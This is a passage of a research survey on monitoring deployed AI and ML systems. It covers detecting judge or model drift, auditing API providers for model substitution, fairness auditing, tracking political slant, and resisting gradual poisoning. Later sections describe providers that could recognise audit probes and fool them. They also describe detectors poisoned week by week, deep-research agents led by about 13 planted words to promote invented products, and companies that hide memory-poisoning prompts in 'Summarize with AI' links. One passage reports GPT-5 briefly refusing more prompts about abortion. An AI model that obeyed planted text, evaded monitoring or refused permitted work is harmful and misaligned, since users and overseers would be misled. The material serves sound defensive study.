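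Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which compares the current error rate with the original one. They prove that the lifetime limit on false alarms still holds, no matter how accurate the judge is. In their experiments, which included a language model scored by another language model, the combined method detected harmful changes sooner than existing methods. It needs new human labels in every period, which also correct for any changes in the judge.

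### Has the product changed, or the judge?

Many teams use a second, more expensive language model instead of human reviewers to score outputs. If that model's provider updates it, the scores can fall even though the product is as good as before. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a way to distinguish this from a real decline in the product.

The method uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items and their human labels. In Li's main configuration, a cheap judge scores every answer the product gives, and a strong judge scores a random 30% of them. After every fifth answer, the strong judge also rescores one of 200 anchors. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the strong judge's anchor scores and the human labels shifts, the strong judge must have changed.

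Two e-processes, the betting games described earlier, run side by side. The first is a prediction-powered game that bets on a fall in the product's quality. It is really a family of games, one for each combination of topic and quality measure, because a single pooled game never detected a mild decline confined to one topic. The second family bets on a change in the gap

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2

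in either direction. For example, suppose the average gap was 0.5 before monitoring began. The judge now gives 0.5 to an anchor that people scored 0.75, so g = 0.375. A gambler who bets on a harsher judge with a stake of 0.8 multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.375) = 1.1. With five quality measures and two directions there are ten such games, and an alarm at $100 in any of them limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 10%.

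A guard window of W items then determines the verdict:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither family of games | No change |
| Anchor games, either alone or no more than W items after the product games | The judge changed |
| Product games, with no anchor alarm by W items later | The product changed |

The window is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm before the judge alarm. If both alarms go off within the window, the rule is to attribute both to the judge, since the product alarm depends on the judge's scores.

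Li tested the method on ratings of assistant answers (the HelpSteer2 dataset) and of summaries (TL;DR). Each condition had 60 runs of 1,200 items, with a change after item 300 in each run.

Li imitated a silent update by replacing the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. The method identified a judge change in all 60 runs on the assistant answers, with a median delay of 498 items, or about 100 anchor scores. On the summaries, it identified the change in 50 of 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one anchor score every 20 items, it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

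The method never attributed this judge update to a change in the product, but this was an easy test because the product games detect only falling scores, and the updated judge raised most scores. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97%, which suggests that two of the 60 successful alarms came before the judge changed. The 60 runs also reuse the same pool of scored items, so they are repeated tests of a single update.

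The harder test used the same judge with a stricter prompt, which lowered most scores. In half of the 120 runs, the product also got worse.

| Guard window | Blamed the judge: assistant answers | Blamed the judge: summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

Li counts all of these as correct attributions, but the operator can't tell from a verdict of "judge" whether the product also declined, and has to recalibrate the judge and then check the product again. The widest window is also a quarter of the run, and it delays the verdict when the product alone is at fault.

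When only the product got worse, the method correctly identified it as the cause in 41 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries. In most of the failures, it detected no change. It wrongly identified the judge as the cause in only two runs on each dataset.

Li also ran two other detectors on the same anchor scores. The first repeated a z-test, a standard hypothesis test, at the 5% level after every new score, which Li describes as the usual industry practice. The second was Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM, with a threshold set using 60 unchanged streams. The table gives results for the assistant answers.

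| Detector | False alarms on unchanged streams | Detected the update | Detected the strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% |

Like the daily tests described earlier, the z-test raises false alarms. In 16 of the 60 runs with a real change, it raised an alarm before the change occurred.

The main configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines in the product. Reducing only the spending on anchors is risky, because a change in the judge may then trigger the product games long before the anchor games. When Li used a large artificial shift in the judge's scores and only 50 anchors, the method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers.

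Anchors can also go out of date when a platform changes its rules, because the frozen labels are no longer correct. People then have to label the anchors again. The anchor games pool all topics, so they are slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

### Too little data in one conversation

Correct answers don't help much if there are too few of them. In the conversation study, the CUSUM rule monitored accuracy directly, with a known right answer at every turn, but caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another.

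Part of the problem was that the rule averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages. It therefore couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34 in some conversations. A later version without this restriction caught 14 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B, but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged ones.

The other difficulty was sample size. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and a monitor averages 20 turns from each of m conversations. For a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate, an 80% chance of detection requires a fall in accuracy, δ, of at least

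δ = (1.645σ₀ + 0.842σ₁)/√(20m)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the change. This comes to 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six and 5 for eighteen. Repeated checks need stricter limits. In simulations of the actual detectors, one conversation was enough only for a fall of about 50 points, while the real falls were 10 to 30 points. Li's method had 900 items after each change, against at most 66 turns here. An operator of a chatbot should therefore pool results across conversations.

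### When acting on a prediction removes the test

Sometimes the correct answer never arrives because people acted on the prediction. Researchers call this performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Doctors who see a high risk can arrange a follow-up appointment, which may prevent the readmission.

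Suppose the model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of returning without follow-up. If doctors follow up with all of them and halve the risk, about 20 return instead of 40. The model now looks badly wrong, and nobody can observe how many would have returned without follow-up.

Comparing only patients who received the same care doesn't solve the problem, because doctors choose who gets which care. Patients without follow-up are mostly those the doctors considered safe, so the model's low-risk predictions look more accurate than they are. This can hide a decline in the model's accuracy for a long time.

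Feng and colleagues compare three remedies. One is to assign some of the care at random. For example, a hospital could follow up 90% of high-risk patients, chosen by lot, and count each of the remaining 10% ten times to represent the whole group. This method, called inverse-propensity weighting, removes the bias, but the estimate depends on few patients, and the hospital has to withhold an appointment from some who might need it. Likewise, a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject.

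If randomisation is unacceptable, the hospital can estimate how likely each kind of patient is to get an appointment and use those probabilities as weights. It has to learn doctors' habits before monitoring starts and then watch for changes in them. The method also assumes that the records contain every important reason for the doctors' choices and that every kind of patient sometimes gets each kind of care. The second assumption is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors then follow it almost every time.

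The third remedy is to check for overconfidence. The model makes two predictions for each patient, one with follow-up and one without, and the hospital tests only the prediction for the care the patient received. An alarm means that the predictions for some group were more extreme than the outcomes justified. This check needs no weights or preliminary phase, but without randomisation it still assumes that the records contain the reasons for doctors' choices. The result is harder to interpret, because an alarm may mean that the model was overconfident from the start.

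Feng and colleagues simulated twelve kinds of sudden change, with false alarms limited to 10% over 4,000 patients. A chart that ignored performativity was fastest when the change affected all patients but among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that corrected for performativity, the overconfidence check consistently had the best chance of detecting the change. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the change affected those without, because randomisation left fewer patients without follow-up. The researchers judged the overconfidence check without randomisation a reasonable choice for this hospital. The simulations assumed that doctors followed the model closely, so a real hospital would need to run its own simulations.

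Blocked messages that nobody reviews create a similar gap in a filter's records, which the next section covers.

### Has the model behind a service changed?

Businesses that rent a model and researchers who study one usually can't see its internal records. They can instead send it the same questions at different times and use a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

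The cheapest method uses the probabilities that some services report for each possible next word. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 services with a one-letter prompt. To measure the method's sensitivity, they made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, some changed by a single step of extra training. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that it rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

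One method of detecting changes in a model needs word probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use text alone. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, is set to zero, so the model should always choose the most likely word. But for a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and tiny variations in the computation decide between them. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, which can be seen in the words it chooses.

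The researchers call these prompts border inputs. They find them by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later compare them with three new answers to each. If two words are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time, so that result on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance that it does so on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

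| Method | What the service must return | Cost of hourly checks for a year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | Probabilities | $0.14 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| Comparison of 50-word-piece answers | Text | $146 | 0.67 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | $332 | 0.88 |

All the costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The border-input figures come from a different set of models, so small differences in AUC mean little.

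Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of the 131 real services they tried. In a separate trial, they checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In its public change log, the provider Together AI confirmed one of these changes, which redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. At these services' prices, checking one service every hour would cost about $0.52 a year.

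When one of these tests raises an alarm, the operator knows to check answer quality more fully. The tests could also complement Li's anchors. A probe can detect within hours that the judge has changed, and the anchors then show how its scores have moved.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

The before-and-after tests can't detect a service that supplied the wrong model from the start. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer from the service and many from the copy for each prompt. They score each answer by how predictable its words are, then rank the service's answer among the copy's. If the models are the same, the ranks spread evenly across prompts, like the conformal p-values described earlier.

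Small differences between models are hard to detect from their text. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text written by four models from text written by cheaper, compressed versions of them. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which can look like a substitution. To allow for this, *API-TAIL* (2026) measures each answer's surprisal, which is higher the less likely the answer is under the trusted copy. It adjusts the copy's temperature until the overall surprisal is normal, which removes differences that affect every answer. It then counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high, and raises an alarm if there are more of them than an honest provider's settings would produce.

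In the paper's tests on 26 apparently honest services, the audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. An audit needs 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16 in total, and a few minutes of computing. The next table shows the audit's power, the probability of detecting a provider that secretly answers some requests with a different but similar model.

| Advertised model and type of request | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted | 10% substituted, 400 requests |
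|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen, ordinary use | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma, ordinary use | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhu and colleagues' test had no power to detect 10% substitution once its threshold allowed for the same range of honest settings. In ordinary use, though, *API-TAIL* also failed almost every time to detect the previous Qwen model when that model came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

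### If the provider recognises the probes

All these tests assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognises the test questions could answer them with the advertised model and give everyone else a cheaper one, and the chart would stay flat. Cai and colleagues warn that this would defeat any audit based on known, fixed prompts.

One-letter prompts that arrive every hour are easy to notice, so Zhu and colleagues use questions that resemble ordinary traffic and send each only once. Their audit is harder to recognise but less sensitive than one that uses specially chosen prompts such as border inputs.

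A provider can also block a test without trying to deceive anyone. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that on 24 September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens sent to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter. The one-token test stopped working for those models on OpenRouter but still worked on OpenAI's own service.

Fixed probes are much better at catching accidental or unannounced updates than deliberate cheating. Stronger proof would need the provider's help. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can certify which model produced an answer, but it works only if providers install it.

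## How can bias against a small group or present since launch be found?

The probes in the previous section show whether a model has changed, but not whether it was fair at launch. As the first section explained, a chart whose baseline already contains the bias can't show that either.

Some models are biased from the start. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals to train three models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. In the first tests, the readmission model's sensitivity (the share of readmitted patients it flagged) was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men. The gap for the pneumonia model was 18 points. Both gaps would have looked normal on a chart that used 2013 as its baseline.

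To find such gaps, an operator can compare the system with a fixed standard, give it a second input that differs only in the group, or compare it with another system.

### A fixed standard

A chart's baseline can be a target error rate. If the target is 2% and a group's error rate is 2.5% at launch, evidence of the excess accumulates from the first day, as it would if the rate had risen to 2.5% later.

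An auditor can also set a limit on the gap between two groups and test whether a model exceeds it. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) simulated such audits on models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a limit of 5 percentage points on the gap between men and women. Some audits checked statistical parity, which compares the share of each group that gets a positive prediction. Others checked equal opportunity, which makes the same comparison only among people who actually earn more than $50,000. After each query, the auditor updated a log-likelihood ratio comparing "above the limit" with "within the limit", and stopped when the evidence for either was strong enough.

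An audit took about 200 queries on average when the parity gap was 17 points and about 2,400 when it was 9 points. At 9 points, 25% to 30% of audits had no verdict after 4,000 queries. The average fell to about 700 if the auditor could also see the raw score behind each decision, though that audit compares scores rather than decisions.

The equal-opportunity audits were harder because they could use fewer people. When the gap was about 8 points, 70% to 80% of these audits ended without a verdict. A fixed-sample test was right every time in these cases, but it couldn't have been wrong, because its sample was the entire pool of 3,362 people used to define the right answer.

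### Paired inputs

A tester can also send the system two inputs that differ only in the group or viewpoint. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 borderline but legitimate messages, each in two dialects, and runs all 2,000 versions through the filter. The filter blocks both versions of 90 messages, only the first-dialect version of 30, and only the second-dialect version of 10.

The filter blocked 12% of the set in the first dialect and 10% of the set in the second. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 15%. But pairs in which the filter treated both versions the same give no information about the difference between dialects. In 30 of the other 40 pairs, it blocked only the version in the first dialect. Without bias, each of the 40 would be equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is only about 0.2%.

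Paired inputs work even when the operator doesn't know which groups its users belong to, because the tester chooses the group. But rewriting a message in another dialect may also change its tone, and the pairs test only the differences that someone thought of.

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) combined 573 questions with 22 variations, some of which added a statement such as "I am a Democrat". All the models analysed were sensitive to these statements, Gemini models most and GPT models least. A voter who mentions their background may want an answer that takes it into account, so this sensitivity isn't always bias.

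A tester can check for political slant by pairing prompts from opposite viewpoints. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistent a model's answers to such pairs are in sentiment and helpfulness. The average score was 64.7% for GPT-5, 43.0% for GPT-5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 would therefore look like a clear improvement to an operator whose baseline was GPT-5.2, but a decline to one whose baseline was GPT-5.

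### Comparing independent systems

If no standard exists, an operator can check whether a system's outputs differ from those of other systems. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions of recent US presidents from −5 to +5. Two configurations gave opposite signs to the same action in only about 4% of comparisons.

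For the first two weeks, Mistral's scores were on average 0.85 points from the mean of the other four. Then Mistral moved the account to a new version of its service, and the distance fell to 0.51. Mistral's own record would have revealed a change, but only by comparison with the others could anyone see that its scores had moved closer to theirs.

Being closer to the others doesn't make a system right. All five configurations gave positive average scores to the Obama and Biden administrations and negative ones to both Trump administrations, but their agreement doesn't show whether this was sound judgment or a shared slant. Vasilyev warns that models trained on similar data may share the same errors. The five also weren't fully independent. Three were Claude models, and the two settings of Claude Opus differed from each other about as little as each differed from itself.

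### Why small groups take so long

Suppose the filter's error rate rises from 2% to 2.5% for a group that sends 5% of the messages and stays at 2% for everyone else. The overall error rate rises only to 2.025%. Checking each group separately leaves little data for each, since only about 10 of the 200 decisions that reviewers check each day concern this group.

The table applies the delay formulas from the earlier section.

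| Chart | Checked items a day | False alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 200 | One every 500 days | 350 days |
| The group alone | 10 | One every 500 days | 155 days |
| The group alone, as one of 20 corrected charts | 10 | One every 500 days across all 20 | 540 days |
| The group alone, with half of all labels | 100 | One every 500 days | 43 days |

The chart for all traffic is almost useless here, because fully investigating each group every 500 days would find the problem after about 250 days on average, compared with 350 for the chart. The 350-day figure assumes a chart designed to detect a rise to exactly 2.025%. The usual chart, designed for a rise to 2.5%, would take about 390 days.

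An operator with 20 groups of this size needs 20 charts. If each gives a false alarm every 500 days, there will be one about every 25 days. The simplest remedy is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowance for false alarms equally among the charts. Each may then give a false alarm only once in 10,000 days, which raises the detection delay to 540 days. Larger changes can still be detected in reasonable time. If the group's error rate doubles to 4%, a chart designed to detect a change of that size does so in about 35 days without the correction and 70 with it.

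The operator could instead accept an alarm every 25 days and check each one with a fresh sample. Each check would need about 5,200 labels from the group to have an 80% chance of confirming a rise to 2.5% and a 5% chance of confirming a false alarm. That averages roughly 200 labels a day, as many as the regular monitoring uses.

Finer groups make the problem worse because each has fewer checked items. Splitting each of 20 languages by five types of sender gives 100 charts, each with two checked items a day.

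Targeted sampling helps if the operator has reason to suspect a particular group, such as complaints or a failed paired test. Giving that group half of all the labels cuts its delay from 155 days to 43. The other 19 groups then share the remaining 100 labels, and their delays grow from 155 days to about 200.

### Errors that a filter hides

Users seldom look at blocked messages, so an operator who relies on complaints will miss most wrongful blocks. Wrongful blocks may also affect some groups more than others. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes research on AI moderation which found that speech about identity is more likely than other speech to be wrongly suppressed. For example, a system may flag a post about disability as a self-harm risk.

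To measure these errors, reviewers must check a random sample of the blocked items. If the filter blocks 6,000 messages a day, 300 of them from the small group, reviewers might check half of the group's blocked messages and one in 20 of the rest. To estimate the total number of errors, they would then count each error found in the group's messages as two and each error found in the rest as 20.

| | Small group | Everyone else |
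|---|---|---|
| Blocked messages | 300 | 5,700 |
| Reviewed | 150 | 285 |
| Wrongful blocks found | 10 | 9 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 20 |
| Estimated wrongful blocks | 20 | 180 |

The estimate is 200 wrongful blocks, or 3.3% of all blocked messages. Without the weights, the operator would divide 19 by 435 and get 4.4%. In the sample, 6.7% of the group's blocked messages were legitimate, about twice the share for everyone else, though one day's counts are too small to rely on.

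This is the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier for hospital patients, so it fails if reviewers never open some kinds of message, such as those the filter is most certain about. Reviewing some kinds very rarely can also delay detection, because the few messages reviewed get large weights. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) derives a bound on detection time that grows roughly with the square of the largest weight.

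The operator could also release a few blocked messages and see whether the recipients want them. Recipients often know better than a reviewer which messages are legitimate, but each release exposes someone to probable spam. Releasing one in 1,000 blocked messages would deliver six a day and reveal about one wrongful block every five days, far too few to monitor a small group. The operator shouldn't release suspected malware, so reviewers would still have to check those messages.

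Outsiders can see some differences between groups in public records. Large platforms in the European Union must file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that reads these records and applied it to the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025. Each day, automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, perhaps because fewer human moderators were working. The figures don't show which language got worse decisions, because the database records the platform's reasons but not whether they were right.

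### Betting on a difference between groups

The betting games in an earlier section tested whether a system had become worse than before. Chugg and colleagues bet on a difference between two groups instead, so the game can detect a bias that was there from the start. At each step the auditor takes one result from each group, and the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(result for group A − result for group B)

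where λ is a stake chosen in advance. Let a result be 1 if the filter blocks a legitimate message and 0 if it doesn't. With λ = 0.3, the wealth grows by 30% when the filter blocks only A's message, falls by 30% when it blocks only B's, and otherwise stays the same. The game is fair if both groups have the same rate of wrongful blocks, so an alarm at $20 again limits the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%.

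Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 2% of B's messages. If it wrongly blocks 4% of A's, a gambler with the best possible stake needs about 860 pairs to reach $20, which takes nearly three months at ten pairs a day. If it wrongly blocks 2.5% of A's, the gambler needs about 10,500 pairs, which takes nearly three years. A real gambler would be slower because they have to learn the stake from the data. The auditor can save time by comparing each message from a small group with the average of many from the large one.

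Chugg and colleagues compared their betting method with an ordinary hypothesis test repeated on each new batch of data from credit, census and health-insurance records. The repeated test was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. When they corrected for the repetition by halving the significance level with each batch, the test was slower than the betting method.

After every decision, the runtime monitors in Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues' *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) estimate a range for the size of the gap between two groups, such as the difference in loan approvals. A pointwise guarantee of 95% applies to each range separately, so a monitor that runs long enough will almost certainly produce a range that misses the true gap. A uniform guarantee of 95% means there is a 95% chance that every range contains the true gap, which requires wider ranges. An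 operator who checks the monitor daily and acts on the first bad result needs a uniform guarantee.

Monitoring either kind of bias requires assumptions about how the system can change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that no monitor can predict long-run fairness without them, because a system can behave one way for any length of time and then switch. They also distinguish current fairness from average fairness over the whole record, which reacts slowly to a recent gap. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier monitor designed for fairness that changes over time. Running it doesn't require knowledge of how the system works, so an outside watchdog could do it.

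### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis and colleagues scored their three surgical models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on about 1.6 million later operations. They compared the original models with versions that an automatic procedure updated whenever predictions for the whole population became less reliable.

All three original models were more accurate for women than for men at the start, and this gap widened over time. Updating the models returned the gap almost to its starting size for readmission, reduced the widening for deaths and made no difference for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell further for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the new gap.

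The gap between men and women in the reliability of the pneumonia model's risk estimates narrowed because the estimates became less reliable for men while staying about as reliable for women. Updates then helped men more and kept the gap from closing. An operator who monitored only the gap would have mistaken the decline for men for progress, so operators also need to chart each group's error rate separately.

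The study was exploratory and tested many trends without correcting for their number, although it used a stricter significance level of 1%. Even with so much data, some groups were too small to analyse by race. The later records include 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients, or about 290 a quarter. The overall death rate of 1% would mean about three deaths a quarter in this group.

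### Political slant over time

Cen and colleagues asked 12 models their questions almost every day from July to November 2024. The answers to some questions might change with the campaign, but others should have stayed stable, so a shift in those pointed to a change in the model. They found both gradual drift and sudden shifts. Some coincided with announced updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions.

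In *Changing Tunes*, researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions about real regulatory changes every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. The models also hedged more over time, which could explain part of the shift if it moved left-of-centre answers towards the middle.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of the chatbots it tested, only Grok had changed significantly in response to political changes in Washington. The two findings may both be right, because Brookings used political quizzes that place a chatbot on a partisan scale, and these might not detect a small shift on particular topics. *Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) compares the results of the same political questionnaire in English and Spanish,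 and argues that the language of the test also affects a model's measured ideology.

A monthly test can easily miss a short-lived change. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project asks models about hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators debated a bill on abortion medication, it recorded that GPT-5 was refusing more prompts about abortion. The refusal rate was back to normal a week later. The timing doesn't show that the debate caused the change.

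Vasilyev found a similar episode in September 2026. On five days in one week, both settings of Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. The share of presidential actions they scored as having no material effect rose to 8% for one setting and 14% for the other, from at most 2.5% on other days. Neither the interface nor the model's answers about itself showed the change, and its cause is unknown. Changing the order of the 40 actions from day to day probably added 0.08 to 0.20 points to the difference in scores between days, so a daily test should keep the order fixed to avoid creating drift of its own.

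An assistant's choice of sources can also slant its answers. Klonick and DiResta report that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10% to 2% in September 2025. Another tracker measured a steady 3.8% in the summer of 2026, before a drop to 0.5% in August. Anyone who began monitoring that summer would have taken 3.8% as normal, although the share had probably been much higher a year earlier.

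### Which standard should a monitor use?

Fairness measures can conflict even when a filter makes no more mistakes for one group than for another. This could happen if, for example, half of group A's messages are spam but only a tenth of group B's are.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam that the filter catches | 98% | 98% |
| Legitimate messages that it blocks | 2% | 2% |
| All messages that it blocks | 50% | 11.6% |
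| Blocked messages that were legitimate | 2% | 15.5% |

The first two rows satisfy equalised odds, which requires the same error rates for each group. The third row fails statistical parity by 38 points. The last row fails predictive parity, which requires a block to be equally likely to be correct for both groups. Changing the filter to fix either failure would generally give the groups different error rates. The measures can also change even if the filter doesn't. For example, if group B began to send less spam, a larger share of its blocked messages would be legitimate.

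In Pitsiorlas and colleagues' study, different measures of bias gave very different results for the same model. One model trained for statistical parity had a parity gap of only 0.4 points between men and women, but an equal-opportunity gap of 32 points. Another had a parity gap of 14 points and an equal-opportunity gap of 2. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* calls choosing a measure a policy choice, because the trade-offs differ between settings such as critical care and routine screening. For a spam filter, the best measure is probably the share of each group's legitimate messages that it blocks, since this is closest to the harm users suffer. Statistical parity is easier to monitor because it needs no labels, but a gap may only reflect real differences in what people send.

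Political neutrality is harder to define. According to Metaxa and Engler, Anthropic aims for even-handedness and OpenAI for objectivity, while Meta wants its models to explain both sides of a contentious issue. Metaxa and Engler question whether neutrality serves the public. They argue that misinformation is more common on the political right and cite research in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. If they are right, a monitor that rewards equal treatment of both sides could penalise accuracy. The opposing worry is that whoever decides what counts as accurate can introduce their own bias. An operator can test accuracy directly on questions with checkable answers, but that doesn't help with questions about values.

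*Language models and political bias* proposes measuring bias against public opinion. The researchers asked four chatbots 22 political questions, 50 times each, and compared the answers with a 2022 survey of Brazilian voters. This avoids using a political scale designed for another country, but it would count a chatbot as biased for correcting a mistake that most people make. The standard would also change as public opinion changed.

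Operators can reduce these disputes by choosing a measure before they see the results and by saving the raw answers. A critic who prefers another measure can then apply it to those answers, even if the chatbot that gave them can no longer be tested.

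## How far does monitoring hold against deliberate, gradual poisoning?

Monitoring can limit the harm from gradual poisoning but can't prevent it. The size of an accidental change doesn't depend on the operator's alarm threshold, and a large one soon triggers an alarm. An attacker, however, chooses the size of the change and has a reason to keep it small to avoid detection. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the data the detector learns from, or one of the monitors whose results the operator combines.

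### Poisoning a detector week by week

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) measured the effect of gradual poisoning on a detector of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The study used data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and it flagged traffic that fitted those patterns badly. Each week it relearned the patterns from the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it had flagged.

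In a simulation, an attacker added extra traffic during training so that the detector would later treat a flood as normal. With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. After one week in which the extra traffic raised the average volume on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%.

Spreading the poisoning over several weeks made it harder to notice. After three weeks, the detector missed 50% of attacks when traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, and more than 70% when it grew by 15% a week. The weekly clean-up did little to stop this, removing only about 5% of the added traffic at growth rates of 5% or less.

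These multi-week results come from simulated traffic with no long-term trend. Abilene's real traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from week to week even without an attack. The simulation was therefore an easy case, which makes the detector's failure more convincing. On a real network, an operator would also struggle to distinguish 5% weekly growth caused by an attacker from ordinary growth.

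Rubinstein and colleagues then changed how the detector learned. Ordinary principal component analysis finds patterns with high variance, which a few extreme values can dominate. Their version instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the median absolute deviation is 1. Changing the 100 to 1,000 leaves it at 1 but raises the standard deviation from 39 to 399. They also used medians to set the alarm threshold. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which performed about as well as the original on clean data.

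*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that an easier remedy, letting the detector learn more patterns, gave no useful protection.

Some detectors resist poisoning without special training. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a regularly retrained neural network that detects attacks on industrial control systems. It withstood poisoning in all ten test attacks. That result may not carry over to text, because an attacker has much more freedom in writing text than in faking a water tank's sensor readings.

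### Planted content and manipulated recommendations

An attacker can slant a web-reading assistant without touching its training data. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied AI systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Pages that anyone can add to, such as Reddit threads, made up 17% to 23% of what three open systems retrieved, and the same pages often came up for many questions on a topic.

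The researchers intercepted the search results in a test environment, so they changed nothing on the live web. They edited the extract from a single page, adding about 13 words that promoted an invented product or business.

| System | Runs in which it received the planted text | Runs in which its report named the invented product |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% |

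In a separate test with 460 questions about dietary supplements, 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist. The researchers couldn't test commercial systems without planting text on real pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that commercial systems' exposure varies widely.

A monitor that looks for unusual reports would probably miss this poisoning, because the attack changes only a sentence or two in each report. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, poisoned reports averaged 0.86 to 0.89 when compared with the clean report on the same question. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80.

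An operator could do better by counting the names an assistant recommends on each topic. A product that goes from no mentions to appearing in 10% of answers would show up within a day in a sample of 200. Staff would then have to check whether the product was real, because a successful new product could cause the same jump. Counting works less well against an attacker who promotes a name that is already common.

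Companies are already trying to influence assistants' recommendations. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it. The companies were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and they hid the prompts behind helpful-looking features such as "Summarize with AI" buttons.

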